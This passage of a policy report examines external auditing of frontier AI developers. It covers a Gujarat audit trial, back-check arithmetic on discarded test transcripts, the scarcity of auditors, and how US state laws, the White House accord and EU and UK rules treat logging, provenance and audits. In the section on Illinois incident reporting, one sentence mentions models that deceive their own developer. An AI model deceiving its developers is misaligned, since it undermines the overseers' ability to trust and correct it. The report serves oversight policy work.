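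The trial is strong evidence that auditors' incentives affect what they report, and that honest reports can change what companies do. But because it introduced the changes together, it cannot show how much random assignment would achieve without central payment or back-checks.

The lesson carries over only partly to AI. Frontier developers also choose their own auditors, but METR depends on them for access rather than fees, so paying auditors from a central pool would not remove that dependence. Gujarat also had a numerical limit, a regulator that could punish violations, and smokestack emissions that a second technician could remeasure. Plants had a reason to clean up once they expected the regulator to receive accurate readings. An accurate report about an AI developer may have less effect if the developer wrote the standard and nobody can penalise it for failing to meet it.

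Back-checks would be the easiest part to copy. In the example of the 300 attempts, suppose the first auditor accepts the developer's decision to discard 40 of them, 6 of which had succeeded. If a second auditor re-reads a random 20 per cent of all 300 transcripts, or 60, they have about a 74 per cent chance of seeing at least one of the six discarded successes. The first auditor, knowing that a check might follow, would also have more reason to look carefully. The developer must keep every transcript and the second auditor must choose the sample, because otherwise the developer could steer both auditors away from the same evidence.

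### Too few auditors

Random assignment needs enough qualified auditors to choose from. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are AI developers, says few outside organisations can carry out rigorous and secure assessments. METR's November assessment took about 27 person-weeks to examine one main question at one company.

Developers also compete with auditors for staff. Fortune reports that people with both technical and governance knowledge often receive lucrative offers from the companies they would audit. One member of METR's November team had received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work, whereas a larger organisation could have assigned someone else.

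Brundage suggests building teams from accounting firms, security testers, safety non-profits and universities, so that no single person needs every skill. His institute, AVERI, does not carry out audits. It had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted for 14 staff over two years. Mixed teams would help most with governance and security, and less with questions such as how much AI speeds up research, where even METR and Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to interpret the evidence.

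New auditors also have to protect what they learn. METR (2026) reports that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March, then systematically probed its public-facing systems in May and tried to reach internal data through a connection accidentally left exposed. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but it considered both incidents near-misses and increased its security spending. A small evaluator with access to several frontier developers would be an attractive target for the same state hackers that those developers struggle to keep out.

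## Laws, standards and voluntary commitments

As of December 2026, no American law in force required a frontier developer to hire an outside auditor. Illinois will be the first state to require one, from 1 January 2028. Six companies have promised the White House that they will hire one sooner, but they face no penalty if they don't. Most of the detailed advice on logging, hashing and tracking data comes from standards bodies and security agencies that cannot enforce it.

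The table compares the main instruments. "Large" developers in the state laws are those with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

| Instrument | Who it covers | Logs | Provenance | Test evidence | Audit | Penalty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Six signatories | Monitoring, no set log | None | Checks of abilities and alignment | External auditor or evaluator | None | Promised; auditors due by 31 December |
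| Executive order, June 2026 | Developers that volunteer | None | None | A month of government access before release | None | None | Voluntary |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers, mainly large ones | None | None | Summaries of risk assessments | Not required | Up to $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers, mainly large ones | None | None | Safety plans and transparency reports | Not required | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Signed; applies from January 2027 |
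| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers, mainly large ones | None | None | Summaries of risk assessments | Yearly and independent, large developers only | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Signed; audits from January 2028 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Companies offering such models in the EU | Serious incidents, for the riskiest models | Technical documents, public summary of training content | Documented tests, for the riskiest models | Not routine | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
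| EU Code of Practice | Companies that sign | Register of where weights are stored | Standard documentation form | Report on each of the riskiest models | Outside evaluators, with exceptions | None of its own | Voluntary |
| UK code and ETSI standard | Any AI developer or operator | System and user actions | Data sources, hashes of models | Security tests before release | Independent testers advised | None | Voluntary |
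| NIST SP 800-218A | Any AI developer | Advised | Advised | Advised | None | None | Voluntary |

### The White House accord and its deadlines

The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and NVIDIA, and the president of OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. (The administration had just adopted "super intelligence" as its official term for AI.) Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control. In the hypothetical company, they would work like this:

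1. Engineers monitor what the model can do and whether it breaks into systems it should not touch.
2. An internal team checks their work, and would ask why they discarded 40 of the 300 attempts.
3. An external auditor or evaluator assesses whether these controls work, including whether the internal team would have noticed the missing attempts.
4. An independent committee of the board hears from all of them and makes sure that someone fixes the problems.

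The accord originally had no deadlines, but on 3 December the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on some. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies will form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a process for introducing the controls by 31 December 2026. They committed to having minimum internal standards for the controls by 31 January 2027, but only "aim" to have the board committee meet by then.

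Stan points out that the accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish. A company that signs a contract with an auditor on 31 December will have kept that promise, even if the auditor publishes nothing in 2027. The accord also doesn't specify which records a company must keep for the auditor, so the quality of the first audits will depend on what each company already logs.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei called it only "a start", while David Sacks, a Trump adviser, said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. The accord leaves room for its measures to become law later. On paper, it goes further than any American statute because its auditor must judge whether the controls work, not just whether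 the company followed its own policy.

### Federal testing before release

An executive order of June 2026 asks developers to give federal agencies a month of early access to advanced models, down from 90 days in an earlier draft (Defense One, *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order*, 2026). Participation is voluntary, and the government gains no power to approve or block a release (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026).

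A month is long enough to test one model for dangerous hacking skills, but probably too short to examine the company that developed it. METR needed eleven weeks to study one main question at Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the order. Their support is unsurprising because the order doesn't require them to do anything.

The task force has taken a harsher tone since the breaches of test environments. In October it told developers to report incidents and warned that it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The warning may influence companies that want federal contracts or goodwill, but the accord does not give the task force the power to impose fines.

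Congress could replace these arrangements with a national law. But the Great American AI Act is only a draft, so it does not bind developers or override state rules.

### Which state laws require an audit

California acted first, when Governor Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. The law took effect in January 2026, according to the New York Law Journal (2025). It requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks. According to Inside Global Tech (2025), the framework must describe, among other things, how the company secures unreleased weights, responds to incidents and uses outsiders to assess risks. A company must therefore describe its approach to outside assessment, but it does not have to commission an audit.

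New York's RAISE Act is similar. Governor Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Earlier drafts required outside audits, but MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final law does not. Lawmakers also cut the maximum fines to a tenth of the original amounts, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The maximum is now $1 million for a developer's first violation and $3 million for each later one.

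Of the three states, only Illinois requires an audit, which the law firm Latham & Watkins calls a significant new obligation. Governor Pritzker signed the law on 7 July 2026. From 1 January 2027, large developers must register with the state and whistleblower protections apply, according to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. The requirements for a published framework and a yearly audit take effect on 1 January 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine thinks the three laws already amount to a national standard in practice, since frontier developers operate in all three states.

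The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the governor's signature, requires the developer to give the auditor everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer has published. The developer may require the auditor to work on its premises and may restrict notes and copies. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. The auditor must describe its methods, list any conflicts of interest and assess the developer's internal controls. The developer must keep the full report for as long as it deploys the model and for five years afterward.

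The developer still chooses and pays the auditor, the same arrangement that produced so many false readings in Gujarat. The developer can also redact the copy it sends to the state, but it must explain the redactions.

How much the audit achieves depends on what the developer promised. Suppose a developer earns $600 million a year and its framework says that no more than 2 per cent of attempts to get malicious software from its model may succeed. An auditor who finds that 9 of 300 attempts succeeded, or 3 per cent, must report a deviation and explain it. If the framework promises only "thorough testing", the same result may break no rule. A developer that earns $400 million a year does not need a framework or an auditor.

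The law also applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. As training becomes more efficient, developers could train equally capable models with less computing and fall below that limit. If the computing needed for a given level of performance kept halving every eight months, as it did from 2012 to 2023, a model that needed 10²⁶ operations when Pritzker signed the law would need about 2 × 10²⁵ by the time audits begin. But companies usually use such gains to train even better models, so their largest ones may well stay above the limit.

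Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 72 hours, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger, but the term is defined narrowly. The theft of a model's weights counts only if it results in death or injury. The July break-in at Hugging Face might not have counted, because it injured nobody and the category for models that deceive their own developer applies only when the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Other state and federal laws may require companies to report ordinary data breaches, but a regulator relying on this law could still miss the warning signs of a worse incident.

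### Rules for the auditors

California passed two more laws on 9 September 2026, both of which apply to auditors. Under SB 813, a state agency will decide how an auditor can qualify as an "independent verification organization". The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) requires the agency to publish its criteria by 1 January 2028 and to consider technical skill, conflicts of interest and independence from the company under review. It explicitly says that no developer has to hire such an organisation, and *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, also describes the framework as voluntary.

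The companion law, AB 1405, creates a state register of AI auditors and, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, bars unregistered people and firms from offering AI audits. The group helped draft the Illinois bill and testified for the California bills. The same source also describes a Virginia law that directs a state commission to study how to license auditors, which could lead to a bill in early 2027.

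Under an earlier version of SB 813, if a certified model harmed someone, courts would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence in such a lawsuit but does not decide it. This change is fairer to victims, since a weak audit cannot shield a careless company, but it removes a strong reason for companies to pay for an audit voluntarily.

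California's criteria are due the same day the Illinois audit requirement takes effect, so the first Illinois auditors may sign contracts before any state has decided what makes an auditor competent.

### The European Union

The EU AI Act allows much larger fines than the state laws. The European Commission can fine a company that offers general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, the maximum would be $600 million. The highest fine in Illinois is $3 million for each repeated violation.

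Since 2 August 2025, the EU AI Act has required companies offering general-purpose models to keep technical documentation and publish a summary of their training content. Companies have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market when the rules took effect. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold, poses a "systemic risk". Its developer must also test it, document the tests, report serious incidents and protect it against theft and tampering.

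The training summary is much less detailed than the records an investigator would need after a poisoning attack. It describes the main sources of data but does not list the address and collection time of every page. The technical documentation is more detailed, but regulators see it only on request.

The Act's explicit logging duty covers "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, but not the training of a frontier model. Providers of high-risk systems must build in automatic logging and keep the logs for at least six months. The Ding case shows that six months would be far too short for a frontier developer's access logs. Most of the duties for high-risk systems were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027.

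The Code of Practice for general-purpose models explains how companies can meet their duties under the Act. Its safety and security chapter asks signatories to protect weights at least against insiders and outside attackers who do not work for a state, roughly the threats that RAND's SL3 addresses. Signatories also keep a register of every device and place that stores the weights. Comparing this register with the activity log would have alerted the invented developer to the stray copy of file 2 on laptop 17.

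The code also calls for independent outside evaluators to test models with systemic risk. A company can skip this testing if the model is about as safe as one that has already passed, or if it cannot find a qualified evaluator after a proper search. Few evaluators are available, so companies could use the second exception often.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused. Meta must still show in some other way that it complies with the Act. The code is voluntary, like the White House accord, but it is much stronger because the law behind it applies even to companies that ignore the code.

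### British, ETSI and NIST guidance

The British government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) gives some of the most specific advice about records. Its 13 principles cover AI systems from design to disposal. Under the code, developers should publish hashes of the model components they share, so that recipients can check them, and record where training data came from and when they collected it. Operators should log what the system and its users do. The code also recommends using independent testers with relevant skills for security tests.

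ETSI, a European standards body, turned the code into a technical specification and then into a European standard, EN 304 223. Nobody has to follow it, but a customer can require it in a contract, which is often how failing to meet a voluntary standard starts to cost a company money. The standard is mainly about security, so a developer could meet it without showing that its safety tests were fair.

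In the United States, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (2023) is the best-known general guide. Transparency Coalition calls it the only generally recognised framework of its kind and says state lawmakers use it as a baseline. It covers how an organisation manages risk and gives engineers few precise instructions.

NIST's SP 800-218A (2024) is more useful to someone running a training job. It adapts NIST's guide to secure software development to generative AI, and recommends protecting weights and training data from unauthorised access, checking data for signs of poisoning or tampering before use, and giving recipients a way to verify a release. The data guidance from NSA and CISA covers similar topics in more detail, and the draft SL5 standard is far stricter. A developer that followed all three would have most of the records an auditor needs, but no American law requires anyone to check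 whether it did.

### Whether to make these measures compulsory

Governments have to make rules for AI before they know which rules work. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, calls this an "evidence dilemma". If lawmakers act too early, they may lock in ineffective policies, but if they wait, people may be seriously harmed. The report defends California's SB 53, which lets companies design their own safety practices but requires them to disclose evidence so that government bodies can check their claims. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) first set out this approach for the state.

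The case for letting companies write their own frameworks is strongest where methods change quickly. A 2024 law requiring a particular multiple-choice test for dangerous knowledge would be nearly useless now. Singer and colleagues also expect disclosures under these frameworks to help lawmakers write better rules later. One of the report's writers has since joined Anthropic and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI, which is relevant to its defence of flexible rules, though both worked on the report before those moves.

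Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that SB 53 requires too little verification. The advocacy group expects that without a strong requirement for outside checks, officials will enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases. It quotes the California report that the law grew out of. That report cited the tobacco industry as proof that companies can mislead the public despite the available evidence, and concluded that transparency alone is not enough. This criticism is persuasive, because a state official who reads that 3 of 260 attempts succeeded cannot learn about the other 40 unless somebody inspects the transcripts. Singer and colleagues partly agree, since they want California to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and get fuller information about serious incidents.

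OpenAI has argued for a single set of rules. In August 2025 it asked Governor Newsom to treat a developer as complying with California's requirements if it had signed the EU code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, told Fortune in June 2026 that safety frameworks should develop through democratic institutions. Duplicate rules waste effort, and filing the same report in three formats for three states would not improve safety. But OpenAI's request would also have let a developer replace a state law with an agreement that has no penalty.

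Illinois found a better compromise by letting developers comply with a federal law or guidance document instead of the state's own rules, provided the federal text is at least roughly as strict on incident reports and requires independent audits. The White House accord probably would not qualify because it imposes no requirements.

Business groups make the opposite complaint, that states are moving too soon. In Illinois, NetChoice pointed to the lack of recognised audit standards. According to a Citizen Portal summary of a hearing in California, the state Chamber of Commerce opposed an earlier version of AB 1405 as "premature" and warned that a register without clear standards would lead to audits of questionable quality. The danger is real, because customers may take registration as a sign of quality. Illinois requires auditors to follow generally accepted standards and best practices but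 doesn't name any, so it has not written a weak method into law. The more likely problem is that each auditor will choose its own standards and developers will favour the least demanding auditors.

Voluntary promises take effect faster than laws. The accord's signatories have about three months after signing to hire an auditor, while Illinois's audit duty starts almost eighteen months after the governor's signature. Companies can also change a promise as soon as a better method appears, but they can abandon it just as easily when it becomes inconvenient. Their record on disclosure is mixed. Google, for example, delayed revealing its models' breaches.

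Penalties would give companies a stronger reason to keep their commitments, but American penalties are small. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a moderately thorough audit costs $1 million or more. A developer that skipped its first Illinois audit would risk a fine of at most $1 million, which might be no more than the audit would have cost. Damage to its reputation would probably matter more than the fine, and repeated violations can bring fines of up to $3 million.

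The worry about small firms applies less to these laws than to AI regulation in general. The heaviest duties in all three states fall on companies with more than $500 million in revenue, for which an audit costs well under 1 per cent of income. The small organisations most likely to struggle are the auditors, who may have to register in one state, obtain a licence in another and prove their competence in a third. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum expects 2027 to be the year of the AI audit (MLex, 2026). If she is right, rules that deter small evaluators could worsen the shortage of auditors just as demand rises.
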